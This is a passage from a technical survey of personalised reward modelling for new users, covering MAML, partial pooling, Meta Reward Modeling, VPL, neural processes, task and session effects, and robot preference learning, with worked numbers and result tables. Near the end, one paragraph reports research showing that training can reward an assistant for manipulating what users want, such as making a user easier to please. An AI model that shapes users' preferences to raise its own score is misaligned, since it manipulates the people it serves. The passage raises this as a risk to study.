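| 16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7 |

With 16 answers, a single step leaves an expected squared error of 0.65, compared with 0.2 for partial pooling and 0.25 for ignoring all other users. Summing the loss over answers makes the step overshoot instead, because the curvature grows with every answer. At 16 answers, s·h is 3.2 and the step moves the weight more than three times as far as it should. A step size that suits support sets of one size can therefore fail on users with many more answers.

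Plain gradient steps also ignore correlations between preferences. Question 1 concerns only thoroughness, so the gradient for the warmth weight is zero and that weight doesn't change. A Gaussian prior with a full covariance matrix would have raised it. Grant and colleagues suggest multiplying the gradient by a learned matrix, so that information about one weight can change another. Learning the base functions has a similar effect, because one base function can combine thoroughness and warmth.

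The match with partial pooling is approximate for the Bradley–Terry model because its loss is only roughly quadratic. In a deep network, taking a few gradient steps still keeps the weights near their starting values, but no simple formula gives the prior that those steps imply.

### Users far from the start

In the quadratic case with equal curvatures, the starting point that minimises the total query loss is the population mean, which favours common tastes. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2020) proved in *Personalized Adaptive Meta Learning for Cold-start User Preference Prediction* that, with two groups of users, the larger group is always at least as close to its true preference after adaptation as the smaller one.

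In the invented population, the mean thoroughness weight is 0.7 and type B's true weight is −1. Even if the support answers point exactly to −1, one step with s·h = 0.2 lowers the weight only from 0.7 to 0.36, so the model still recommends the thorough answer. Three steps lower it to −0.13, which reverses the recommendation.

Yu and colleagues found a gap of this kind in MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. A MAML-based recommender had a mean squared error of 1.41 for the 65% of users with common profiles and 1.51 for the rest. To reduce the gap, they predict a separate step size for each user from the user's profile and from similar users, so that the model can adapt more for users far from the starting point. This method needs some information about the user besides the answers, which a chatbot company may not have.

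### Meta Reward Modeling

In Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), Cai and colleagues applied MAML to a reward model that computes a weighted sum of two base functions, with separate weights for each user. The base functions take as input an embedding of the response, which is the list of numbers an existing reward model uses to represent it. Step 2 changes only the user's two weights. Step 4 updates both the shared starting weights and the base functions.

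To help users whom the model predicts badly, MRM gives them more influence in step 4. It multiplies each user's query loss by

sigmoid((loss − threshold) / 0.5)

In the main experiments, each batch has two users and the threshold is their median loss. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold lies midway, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40, so the emphasis on the higher-loss user is mild. Sharper versions did worse. With batches of eight, concentrating on the hardest 10% of users lowered average accuracy without helping the worst-served users. The formula also treats a high loss the same way whether it comes from unusual tastes or careless answers.

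The researchers split PRISM and Reddit TLDR into training users and new users much as Bose and colleagues had, again with 50 answers from each new Reddit TLDR worker. They repeated the random split 20 times. During meta-learning, 10% of a user's training answers served as the support set and 90% as the query set. For a Reddit TLDR worker with 100 training answers, that is 10 comparisons in the support set and 90 in the query set. A PRISM user has only about three training conversations, so the support set there can hold little more than one comparison.

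The table shows the percentage of new users' test choices that each method predicted correctly. GPO is a neural network that takes a user's earlier choices as input and predicts the next one. SynthesizeMe uses a language model to write a description of the user and judge responses using that description.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 answers per training user | Reddit TLDR, 150 answers per training user |
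|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Pooled model | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| MRM, same embeddings | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

Cai and colleagues calculate their headline gains from the last row, which benefits from a newer version of the underlying reward model. With the same embeddings, MRM beats the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 and 1.3 points on Reddit TLDR. Its lead over the best other method is 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as large as the variation between random splits. The researchers mark only the last row as significantly better than the best baseline.

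LoRe's ten-point lead over the pooled model on PRISM, reported by Bose and colleagues, becomes a 1.1-point deficit in this table. On Reddit TLDR with 100 answers per training user, its lead shrinks from 6.2 points to 0.8, mostly because the pooled model does much better here. Either the two teams' data differed in some detail or the earlier baseline had poor settings, and both possibilities are reasons to distrust large gains over a pooled model.

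To find out which parts of MRM matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. These results are for new PRISM users. The last three columns give each version's average accuracy on the 10%, 20% and 50% of users it predicted worst.

| Version | All users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MRM | 64.9 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| No extra weight on hard users | 64.5 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 52.7 |
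| One network for the whole reward, adapted in full | 63.8 | 37.2 | 42.8 | 52.5 |
| No meta-learning | 63.1 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 51.4 |

Meta-learning made the largest difference. Without it, each user's weights start from scratch, and accuracy falls to 63.1%, below the pooled model's 64.2%. On PRISM, personal weights therefore lower accuracy unless the model learns where to start them. The network that adapts all its parameters also falls below the pooled model, probably because it has far more parameters to fit from one or two comparisons. Weighting hard users more heavily adds 0.4 points overall and 0.7 for the worst 10%.

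Even the full method correctly predicts the answers of the worst-served 10% of users only 37.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this is sampling noise, since a person with only a handful of test answers can score badly by luck. The difference between versions of the method is about the same for these users as for everyone, so meta-learning seems to improve accuracy for users in general more than it specifically helps people with rare tastes.

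Little of MRM's gain seems to come from personal weights. A model with one base function did almost as well as a model with two, and adding more brought no noticeable improvement. With a single base function, changing a user's weight rescales every score but doesn't change the ranking of responses unless the weight changes sign, so the model predicts the same choices for practically everyone.

The second detail is that MRM adapts to each user with a single step of Adam, an optimiser that divides the gradient by its recent size. If Adam starts afresh for each user, that step moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate, which is 0.001 on PRISM, whether the user has given one answer or fifty. Two weights that each move up or down by 0.001 allow only four personal models. Shifts this small can change a prediction only when the two responses have nearly equal scores, unless the base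 functions produce very large numbers. Neither the main comparison nor the ablations test the starting weights without adaptation, which would show how much the personal step contributes. Part of the gain may come from better base functions, as it may have for LoRe.

MRM outperformed the other methods at every number of answers that Cai and colleagues tried with new users, including the smallest. LoRe improved noticeably only with more answers.

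### Networks that read a user's answers

Amortised inference adapts to a new user without gradient steps. A second network, the encoder, takes the user's answers and outputs a vector that describes the user, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The encoder estimates the user's preferences in a single calculation, but it must first be trained on many users.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed the best-known early version, VPL. A frozen language model turns each response into an embedding. The encoder processes each answered pair, combines the pairs with an attention layer, which learns how much each one should count, and outputs a Gaussian over the user vector z. A small network then scores any new response from its embedding and a sample of z. Training maximises

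log-probability of the user's choices given z − KL(encoder's Gaussian, prior)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty does the work of shrinkage. If a user's answers carry little information, the encoder loses least by returning something close to the prior.

VPL did better than a pooled model on simulated users. In one test, half of the users chose the more helpful response and half the more honest one, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the two types disagreed. A pooled model could only score 50% on these pairs, while VPL scored 75%. With four types of user, the pooled model scored 53% and VPL 61%. Each simulated user answered between two and eight questions from a fixed pool. On larger datasets, the encoder learned well only when the researchers made four or eight training copies of each labelled pair, each with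 a different set of the user's other answers. On real people, in the comparison by Cai and colleagues, VPL scored 0.1 to 0.3 points below the pooled model in every setting.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also objects that VPL's encoder needs a fixed number of answers from every user, and that its training data must show which answers came from the same annotator. The paper's method instead looks for directions of disagreement in a crowd's anonymous answers, and can then adapt to a new user from any number of answers.

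*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed number by using a neural process, a network trained to predict a whole function from whatever examples are available. In its simplest form, the encoder turns each answered pair into a vector, averages the vectors and transforms the result into z. An average exists for any number of pairs and doesn't depend on the order of the answers. In each training round, the researchers drew one user, gave the encoder between 0 and 10 of that user's answers and scored the predictions on 20 pairs. The data are divided into support and query sets as in MAML, but the encoder replaces the gradient steps.

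In a simulation with two types of user who never make mistakes, accuracy rose quickly with the number of answers:

| Answers from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% |
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 88.2% |
| 5 | 93.6% |
| 10 | 97.2% |

With no answers from a user, the model matched the pooled model's 75%, so new users don't need a separate model. With ten answers, it performed nearly as well on the helpfulness and honesty data as models trained separately for each type.

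These conditions are generous, as Kobalczyk and colleagues show. Suppose two equally common types of user disagree on a share c of all pairs. An answer to a pair on which they agree reveals nothing about the user's type, so even the best possible guess of the type is wrong (1 − c)/2 of the time after one answer and (1 − c)ⁿ/2 of the time after n independent answers. If the types disagree on half of all pairs, the error is 25% after one answer and 6% after three. If they disagree on a tenth, it is 45% after one and still 17% after ten. Low disagreement in the training data also weakens the encoder. An encoder trained on data in which the types disagreed on half the pairs was markedly worse at telling users apart than encoders trained on 75% or 100% disagreement. Real preference data can contain far less disagreement than 50%, as Pick-a-Pic does.

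*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) predicts a user's choices from their earlier answers, without a separate user vector. It arranges the answered pairs in a matrix, where each column holds the user's choice and the difference between the two responses' features. The last column holds a new pair with the choice missing, and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, predicts that choice.

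### Costs at deployment

| Method | Work when a user gives new answers | Stored for each user |
|---|---|---|
| MAML on the whole network | Gradient steps through the whole network | A full copy of the network's weights |
| MRM | One gradient step on two weights | Two numbers |
| VPL or neural process | One pass through the encoder for the answers | One vector, with 256 numbers in the model of Kobalczyk and colleagues |
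| In-context transformer | None | The answers themselves, which the network rereads for every prediction |

All four methods may also need to run a large frozen model to embed the responses a user has judged. This takes the same compute for each method, and for MRM and the encoder methods it probably takes more than everything in the table. The gradient of a gradient adds compute during training but not when serving a user.

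With enough answers and enough steps, gradient descent reaches the user's own optimum, even for an unusual user, as long as some combination of the base functions can express it. An encoder learns to recognise only the kinds of user in its training data. For a very different user, it may return a vector for the nearest familiar type, and further answers may not correct it. However, an encoder can learn how much weight to give the answers depending on how many there are, so the developer doesn't have to choose a number of steps.

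### The objection from recommender systems

The cold-start problem arose in systems that recommend films or products long before it arose in chatbots, and by the early 2020s meta-learning was the most popular approach to it in research. Buffelli, Strzalka and colleagues (2023) argued that this was the wrong approach in *Is Meta-Learning the Right Approach for the Cold-Start Problem in Recommender Systems?* Adapting by gradient steps gives every user a separate set of weights, which a company must compute or store, load for each request and keep separate when it processes many users at once. They saw this as unworkable for services with billions of users and strict limits on delay. They also argued that the added complexity did not improve accuracy.

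For that second claim, the researchers compared two established models, DeepFM and DropoutNet, with recent meta-learning methods on four public datasets, tuning the settings wherever the original developers had not published good ones. They also tested a simple model of their own. The table shows the results for new users and familiar items. For the first three datasets, the score measures the quality of the top five recommendations, where 1 is perfect. For KuaiRec, it measures how well each model separates liked from disliked videos, where 0.5 is chance.

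| Dataset | Better of the two established models | Median of five meta-learning methods | Best of five meta-learning methods | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBook | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.927 |
| MovieLens | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0.922 | 0.852 |
| Yelp | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.940 | 0.887 |
| KuaiRec | 0.716 | 0.584 | 0.681 | 0.634 |

The established models did at least about as well as a typical meta-learning method. The best meta-learning method beat them on three of the four datasets, but which method was best varied. MAMO, for example, came first on MovieLens and Yelp but last of the five on DBook. A developer choosing a method in advance could not have counted on beating the established models. The researchers report no error bars.

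Meta-learning methods see a new user's support answers when they adapt, so Buffelli and colleagues gave the ordinary models the same answers as extra inputs to make the comparison fair. Their simple model processes the user's ratings with a network that sums over them, much as a neural process averages over them. The study is therefore evidence against taking gradient steps for each user, but not against learning from many users how to interpret a few answers, since the winning alternatives also do that.

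The objection about storage and compute hardly applies to MRM. Storing two numbers for each of a billion users takes about 8 gigabytes, and a server can compute the base functions for many users in one batch, then apply each person's weights. The objection does apply to adapting a whole reward model for every user, which was also less accurate in the MRM paper's ablation.

The objection about accuracy largely applies here too. On PRISM, a carefully fitted pooled model matched or beat four of the five personalised methods that Cai and colleagues compared with MRM, and MRM's own lead was under a point. The recommender benchmarks may also share a weakness with PRISM, where the swapped weights in the study by Eldagla and colleagues suggested that a person's own answers don't help. On Yelp, Buffelli and colleagues removed a new user's own ratings from the inputs of their simple model, and its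 score rose from 0.887 to 0.905. Removing profile features such as location lowered it to 0.816. If a person's own answers don't help on a benchmark, it can't show which method makes the best use of them.

The evidence for MRM also doesn't separate meta-learning from simpler ways of using a shared starting point. The version without meta-learning fitted each user's weights independently, with nothing to pull them towards the population. Its loss of 1.8 points measures the value of a good starting point, which MAML is only one way to get. MRM was not compared with ordinary partial pooling, which estimates the population's mean weights, then fits each new user with a penalty for moving away from them. Other results suggest that partial pooling would do well. Barreto and colleagues adapted to new users by plain logistic regression on shared features, which has a single best solution that standard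 software finds reliably. Shenfeld and colleagues also did not use MAML in their successful test on volunteers, and they had learned the base functions from synthetic data alone.

*RESUS* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is a method of this kind from recommender research. It trains one shared model to predict clicks for all users and a small second model to predict how an individual departs from it. For a new user, one version fits the second model by ridge regression, which penalises large weights and has an exact formula, so it needs no gradient steps. Training on many users sets the strength of the penalty, just as it sets the step size when a developer tunes MAML. The paper reports better predictions than earlier cold-start methods with less computation, and the largest gains for users with the fewest clicks.

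*Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 220 papers, still lists meta-learning as a standard family of methods, alongside others that draw on social networks, data from other services and language models. For reward models, it takes less work to fit a strong pooled model first, then add a penalised fit of a few user weights with the penalty tuned on query sets, and turn to MAML or an encoder only if it beats both on real users.

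## Extending the model to new tasks and sessions

The methods so far build a model for a person with no history. A known user can also be a cold start, as in the lease example, when all their history is from other tasks. To predict that user's preferences on a new task, a developer has to separate the preferences that hold everywhere from those specific to one task or session.

### Five terms in a user's weights

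A standard way to do this is to write the weights as a sum:

weights = population mean + user effect + task effect + user-by-task effect + session effect

Suppose the population's mean weight on thoroughness is 0.7 and the effect for a type B user is −1.7. Questions about leases raise everyone's weight by 0.8, because mistakes there are expensive. This user once lost a deposit, which adds another 0.9 on leases, and being busy this morning subtracts 0.3. The sum is 0.4, so today the user will mildly prefer the thorough answer. A model with only the first three terms would give −0.2 and favor the plain answer.

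| Term | What it describes | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Population mean | What people like on average | Many users on many tasks |
| User effect | How one person differs from others on every task | That person's answers on several tasks |
| Task effect | How a task shifts everyone's weights | Several users' answers on that task |
| User-by-task effect | What is peculiar to this person on this task | The person's answers on this task in several sittings, their answers on other tasks, and other people's answers on this one |
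| Session effect | How one sitting differs from the person's usual weights on the task | Several answers in each of several sittings |

When data are missing, the model can't estimate some terms separately. If a user has only asked about recipes, it can estimate only the sum of the user effect and the user-by-task effect. If all the answers came from one session, that sum also includes the session effect.

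The variances of these terms determine how much a user's history can help. Suppose the user effect has variance 1 and the user-by-task effect has variance 0.5, and ignore sessions for now. The task effect is the same for everyone, so users' weights on a new task have variance 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Perfect knowledge of the user effect explains 1 / 1.5 of that, or two thirds, and no amount of data from the user's other tasks can explain the rest. If weights also vary between sessions with variance 0.25, the share explained for any one session falls to 1 / 1.75, or 57%.

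Learning the user effect perfectly also requires many tasks. Unlimited answers on K other tasks determine the user's weights on those tasks exactly, but the average of those weights still includes some variation specific to each task. The share explained is then 1 / (1.5 × (1 + 0.5/K)).

| Other tasks on which the user's weights are known exactly | Variation explained on a new task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
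| 2 | 53% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 10 | 63% |
| Unlimited | 67% |

Spreading questions across many tasks works better here than asking them all about one. With the noise variance of 4 per answer used earlier, 40 answers about one task explain 42% of the variation on a new task, while four answers on each of ten tasks explain 58%.

Leaving out the user-by-task term makes a model overconfident. For example, if a user has given 400 answers about recipes and ten about leases, a model without the term treats all 410 alike, so the lease answers supply 2% of the evidence about what the user wants in a lease. With the term, partial pooling gives the lease answers a weight of 68%.

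Developers can check whether a term is worth keeping by removing it, as Eldagla and colleagues did with the user effect. The same test works for the user-by-task effect.

### How far people's preferences carry over

The variances of 1 and 0.5 are invented, and there is little evidence about the real ones. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) tests whether language models can use a person's history on other tasks to suit that person on a new one. Condensing the history into direct instructions raised preference scores by 0.244 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.177 to 0.313), with higher scores in 48 of 65 comparisons. Supplying the full history raised them by 0.204. Both approaches also made some models more likely to fabricate evidence in their answers. The benchmark covers only two users, so it shows that some preferences transfer but can't establish what share transfers for people in general.

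Psychology experiments offer a cleaner test, because the same person does several well-defined tasks. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) adapts a language model trained on people's choices in these experiments to predict a person's choices on one task from their behaviour on another. On tasks absent from training, it predicted better than the original model, though worse than it did on familiar tasks. In one case, it used a person's play on a gambling task to predict their appetite for risk on a card task. Its internal state separated cautious from bold players more clearly when the input also described the card task, so the description helps the model pick out which parts of a person's history matter.

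Some systems store a user's preferences as text, which a different model can read for a different task. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) found that its summaries carried over to new domains better than its baselines' summaries did. Deciding what belongs in the summary is difficult. *Learning What to Keep* (2026) trains a model to update a reusable description of a user after each piece of feedback. The reward rises with each kind of preference the model correctly updates or leaves alone, and falls with each one-off detail it stores, such as a name or a requirement that applied to a single request. This reward corresponds to keeping the user effect and discarding everything specific to the task or the session.

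Preferences can also depend on the situation within a task. Huang, Luo and Liu (2021), in *Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments*, studied drones searching an earthquake site. About 20 volunteers helped define aggressive, medium and reserved operators, whose preferred speed and height changed near obstacles or targets. The researchers used MAML to adapt a neural network to each operator. The network took the situation as an input, so each adapted version covered all the situations. After two updates, it had a lower error than a network without meta-learning. Almost all of the roughly 20,000 operators were simulated, so the study provides little evidence of how much real people's preferences vary with the situation.

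### Few-shot preference learning for robots

Robotics researchers have studied new tasks more than anyone else, because a robot that needs thousands of human judgements for every new chore is impractical. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) treated each task the way the methods in the previous section treat each user. They started from PEBBLE, which learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of a robot's behaviour. PEBBLE learns each task from scratch, and needed 25,000 comparisons to teach a simulated arm to open a drawer.

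They first used MAML to pre-train a reward model on comparisons from 10 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. A script supplied the answers by comparing each clip's true reward. For a new task, the procedure then repeats four steps:

1. Choose pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and ask which clip is better.
2. Add the answers to all the earlier ones for this task.
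3. Reset the reward model to its pre-trained weights and adapt it to the whole collection.
4. Train the robot on the adapted reward until the next round of questions.

The method was tested on six tasks absent from pre-training, with a twentieth of the largest number of comparisons given to PEBBLE. Its success rate was near 100% on almost all of them, and it matched a robot trained directly on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller number of comparisons. Halving that number made little difference to the method's results on three of the tasks.

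The reset in step 3 matters. Hejna and Sadigh also tried starting from the pre-trained weights and continuing to update them as answers arrived, without resetting. This beat PEBBLE but did worse than the full method. Without a reset, the gradient steps accumulate and move the model further from what it learned in pre-training. With a reset, each update starts again from the pre-trained weights and trains on all the answers together.

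Real people were harder to learn from than the script. The pairs on which the reward models disagreed often looked identical to a person, so Hejna and Sadigh let people skip questions and mixed in more randomly chosen pairs. With human answers, the method did better than PEBBLE at closing a window and at two simpler tasks with a hidden goal. The researchers also trained policies in simulation and tested them on a physical arm. With their method, the arm stopped an average of about 6 centimetres from a hidden target, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres with PEBBLE.

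The pre-trained reward held the method back on closing a door, because it encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first when the robot could simply slam its arm into the door. PEBBLE, which had no pre-trained reward, made progress on this task even though it failed completely on the window task. A few answers can't move the model far enough to fit a task very different from the earlier ones, just as they can't for a user with rare tastes. Hejna and Sadigh expect a model trained from scratch to do better on such a task.

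The twentyfold reduction doesn't count the comparisons used in pre-training, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, put at roughly ten thousand across the ten tasks. It also reflects only the task effect. The scripted answers came from each task's true reward, so there were no differences of taste to learn, and in the human trials the researchers counted an answer as correct when it agreed with that reward.

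### Transfer without answers on the new task

Wang and colleagues aim to learn a new task without asking any questions about it, using 100 human comparisons on each of a few earlier tasks, usually three. Their system learns to represent a pair of clips by the difference between them, in a form meant to be similar across tasks. On a new task, it matches each pair to earlier pairs that play a similar role and copies their answers. Each copied answer has a weight between 0 and 1, which is the product of two factors. The first is the share of matched pairs that agree on the answer, and the second shrinks as the new pair becomes less similar to the earlier data. If 90% of the matches agree and the new pair is as familiar as an average earlier one, the second factor is 0.37 and the weight is 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.33.

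This system matched or beat methods that had true preference labels for the new task, possibly because it also started with a pre-trained reward model. Moving to a different robot lowered its results by 5 to 15 percentage points. Hejna and Sadigh's MAML-based method did poorly when given the same small set of earlier comparisons plus 100 human answers on the new task, so MAML seems to need far more pre-training data than most developers have.

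The approach relies on people wanting similar things across tasks, such as efficient and steady movements. It has no term for the individual user, and success rates can't show whether adding one would help.

A task effect is easier to predict if parts of it recur in other tasks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) attaches a reason to every choice so that the model learns which features drove the choice. The researchers trained models on pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and placing it past a wall, then tested them on plain picking and placing, which is the third task without the wall. Models trained with and without reasons did equally well on the training tasks, but those trained with reasons did better on the new one. The choices and reasons were simulated.

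### Learning a reward prior from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning can also infer a reward function from demonstrations of a task, but a few demonstrations fit many reward functions. If someone walks round a table to reach the kitchen, they may dislike the table, prefer that side of the room or be avoiding a collision. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) used demonstrations of other tasks to narrow the possibilities. A home robot's destination changes from task to task, but it should always avoid obstacles, and a reward model can learn that from earlier tasks.

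Their method assumes that a demonstrator follows a path with probability proportional to exp(total reward along the path). It then applies MAML, with demonstrations in place of a user's answers. The gradient depends on the difference between how often the robot would visit each place under the current reward and how often the demonstrators visited it. If the robot would spend 40% of its steps in the kitchen and the demonstrators spent 10% of theirs there, the update lowers the kitchen's reward. The method requires a lot of computation because the computer must work out the robot's best behaviour again each time the reward changes. In two test domains, it learned rewards for new tasks directly from images with much less data than existing methods.

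*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) handles large populations of interacting agents and doesn't need labels showing which task each demonstration came from. A network infers a hidden task variable from one new demonstration, much as VPL infers a user vector from answers. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) uses demonstrations of many tasks to learn one target task from little data. It contrasts this with meta-learning, which it says aims at fast adaptation across a whole suite of tasks. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) applies MAML to chatbots, treating each language as a task and adapting the reward model to a new language from a few comparisons. All three methods adapt to new tasks, so a developer who wants to model both user and task effects has to add the user effect.

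### Moods, fatigue and changing goals

There is little evidence about sessions. Most of it comes from simulations and studies of a few annotators, and none of it gives a usable estimate of how much a person's reward varies from one session to the next.

The clearest sign of a session effect comes from one of the two people who marked annoying items from research papers for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). This annotator marked 5.6% of the recent items in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, with no trend within either batch. A session effect would produce this pattern. However, the researchers had analysed the first batch before the annotator labelled the second, which may have changed what the annotator noticed. The annotator may also have become quicker to call something annoying without disliking it more.

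Fatigue affects a user's answers more than the preferences behind them, so a developer who mistakes it for a change of taste will update the wrong part of the model. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, steadily for two annotators and less clearly for the third. Agreement fell most steeply in the late batches, where long runs became common. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people were labelling with less thought, though runs would also lengthen if the later batches happened to contain more items of one kind.

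Real changes of preference may be rare over short periods. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for people in PRISM who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. Of 44 such inconsistencies, the researchers attributed one to a genuine change of preference, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, and 29 to the lack of any real opinion or to the way the scores were collected. These are judgements about other people's reasons, and identical replies tend to be trivial ones such as greetings, on which few people have firm views.

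Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could call a response slightly or much better, and they repeated judgements after three days. The slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. A better design would repeat some questions within a sitting as well as between sittings. This would help separate noise, which lowers agreement in both cases, from a session effect, which lowers it only between sittings.

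*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) models a driver as having a small number of moods, such as calm and impatient, each with its own reward function. After every scene, the chance of being in each mood depends on what the driver has just experienced and on how easily people move between moods. Suppose another car cuts in, which raises the log-odds of impatience by 1. If both moods were equally likely beforehand, the chance of impatience is now sigmoid(1) = 73%. If the driver was calm, and calm drivers stay calm 80% of the time by default, it is 40%.

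If the comparisons were separate, shifts in a driver's mood would look like noise. Bıyık therefore asks questions in short sequences, where each scene continues from the driver's last choice. Each sequence opens with a scene that needs no answer and is meant to reset the driver's mood. This assumes that mood depends only on recent experience. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to ignore the user's mood in the last conversation when a new one begins.

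### When to carry a session's estimate forward

Whether to ignore it depends on how long session effects last. Let φ be the correlation between the session effects of two successive sittings. The best forecast for the next sitting is then

next weights = user's average on this task + φ × (estimated session effect)

φ sets how much of the estimated session effect carries over to the next sitting, from none at 0, where the model returns to the user's average, to all of it at 1. The estimate also needs to be shrunk toward zero before it enters the formula. With a session variance of 0.5 and eight answers at a noise variance of 4, the sampling variance is also 0.5, so the answers get half the weight. If they suggest a weight on thoroughness 1.0 below the user's usual one, the model should use 0.5 below for the rest of the sitting. An hour later, with φ at 0.8, it should start from 0.4 below.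 A week later, φ may be close to 0. If many users have come back, developers can choose φ for each length of gap by testing how well it predicts the first answers of the next sitting.

A lasting change of goals needs different treatment because it moves the user's average. In the example, the measured shift for one sitting has a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 1.0 is ordinary. An average shift of 1.0 over nine separate sittings would be three standard deviations, which is hard to explain without a real change.

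*PREFER* (2026) writes summaries of product reviews and learns which aspects each reader cares about. When a simulated reader's interest moved from one aspect to another, the system's estimates lagged because it gets feedback only after each summary. A version that chose its evidence with some randomness recovered better than one that kept selecting what had worked before, which had few chances to detect that the reader's interests had changed.

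*PEARL* (2026) studies how to forget outdated preferences while keeping the rest. In one test, the tastes of 75% of simulated users reversed over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. Every method's average reward fell sharply during the change, but exploring in that period helped once tastes had settled. The researchers did not test preferences that keep drifting, which they consider unrealistic. Checking that assumption would require long records of real users.

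Modeling changing preferences carries a further risk because the system can influence how they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats a person's reward function as part of the state that the AI's actions affect, and shows that existing training methods can then reward the AI for questionable influence over what people want. An assistant could raise its score by making a user easier to please, so developers must decide which version of the user's preferences counts.

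### Raters who are still learning what they like

A new user may not yet know what they like. Someone trying a film service may explore every genre before discovering that they love thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analysed what an observer can infer in this situation in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In their model, the learner repeatedly picks an option and experiences its reward. The observer sees only the picks and tries to estimate the reward function, which stays fixed.

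How much an observer can infer about a learner's rewards depends on how the learner learns. A no-regret learner's average reward eventually catches up with that of always picking the best option. The observer can find this learner's best option by assuming that the latest pick is the favourite, and the observer's total loss from this rule is at most 1 more than the learner's own. But no rule can recover the rest of the reward function. For example, always picking option 1 is optimal both when it is the only good option and when all the options are equally good, so the observer cannot distinguish the two cases even with endless data.

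The second kind of learner, a Boltzmann learner, picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's current estimated reward), where β is the rationality coefficient. Its estimates approach the true rewards over time. It still picks bad options sometimes, but it picks worse ones less often, so an observer can recover each option's reward, up to a constant, by taking the logarithm of the option's share of the picks and dividing by β.

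Suppose β is 1 and the user's settled habits are 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% horror. The true reward gap between thrillers and horror is ln(60/10) = 1.79. If the user explores by spreading the first 20 of 100 picks evenly across the genres, the estimated gap is 1.32. After 1,000 picks, it is 1.74. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero in this way if the learner improves fast enough. The bound is weakest when the user rarely picks some option, because a few exploratory picks then distort its share most.

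The analysis is theoretical and assumes that the observer knows β. An observer who assumes a β of 1 when it is really 2 will estimate every reward gap at twice its true size. The analysis also considers only an observer who watches the user and cannot ask questions. A developer who can ask questions can learn more, for example by asking a user who only watches thrillers to compare comedy with horror. Hejna and Sadigh's system and most others therefore ask new questions for each new task.

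## Making first predictions and choosing first questions

An assistant usually has to respond to a new user before that user has compared any responses. Its first prediction of the user's preferences therefore relies on other people's answers and any text the user has already written. The system should then ask the questions that will most improve its next predictions.

### Predicting before any answer

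The simplest way to predict a new user's preferences is to use the pooled model. Another is to use the average person's weights, which are (0.7, 0.7) in the invented population. A developer with a prior can instead calculate how likely each type is to prefer a response, then average those probabilities, weighting each type by its share of the population. The table shows the predicted chance that a new user prefers a thorough response to a plain one. The pooled model in the table was fitted to questions 1 and 2, where responses differ by one unit.

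| Difference in thoroughness | Average person's weights | Pooled model | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 67% | 62% | 62% |
| Three units | 89% | 81% | 61% |

Only the last column is correct. As a response gets more thorough, nearly all type A users prefer it, nearly all type B users reject it, and type C users remain indifferent, so the overall share who prefer it levels off at 60%. A model with a single set of weights can't represent this leveling off, so its confidence keeps rising as the response gets more thorough.

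All three methods favour the thorough response, so a system would deliver the same answer whichever it used. But averaging over the prior also retains information about how users differ, which the system needs to choose a question that would tell them apart.

Writing for the average user can work well. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose and colleagues scored responses on a scale where 0% is a response written with no knowledge of the user and 100% is one written with the user's full list of preferences. Responses written for the population's average preferences scored 72% to 82% on four sets of tasks, without asking the user any questions. The users were simulated, and the average came from other simulated users' complete lists of preferences, which a company would first have to collect.

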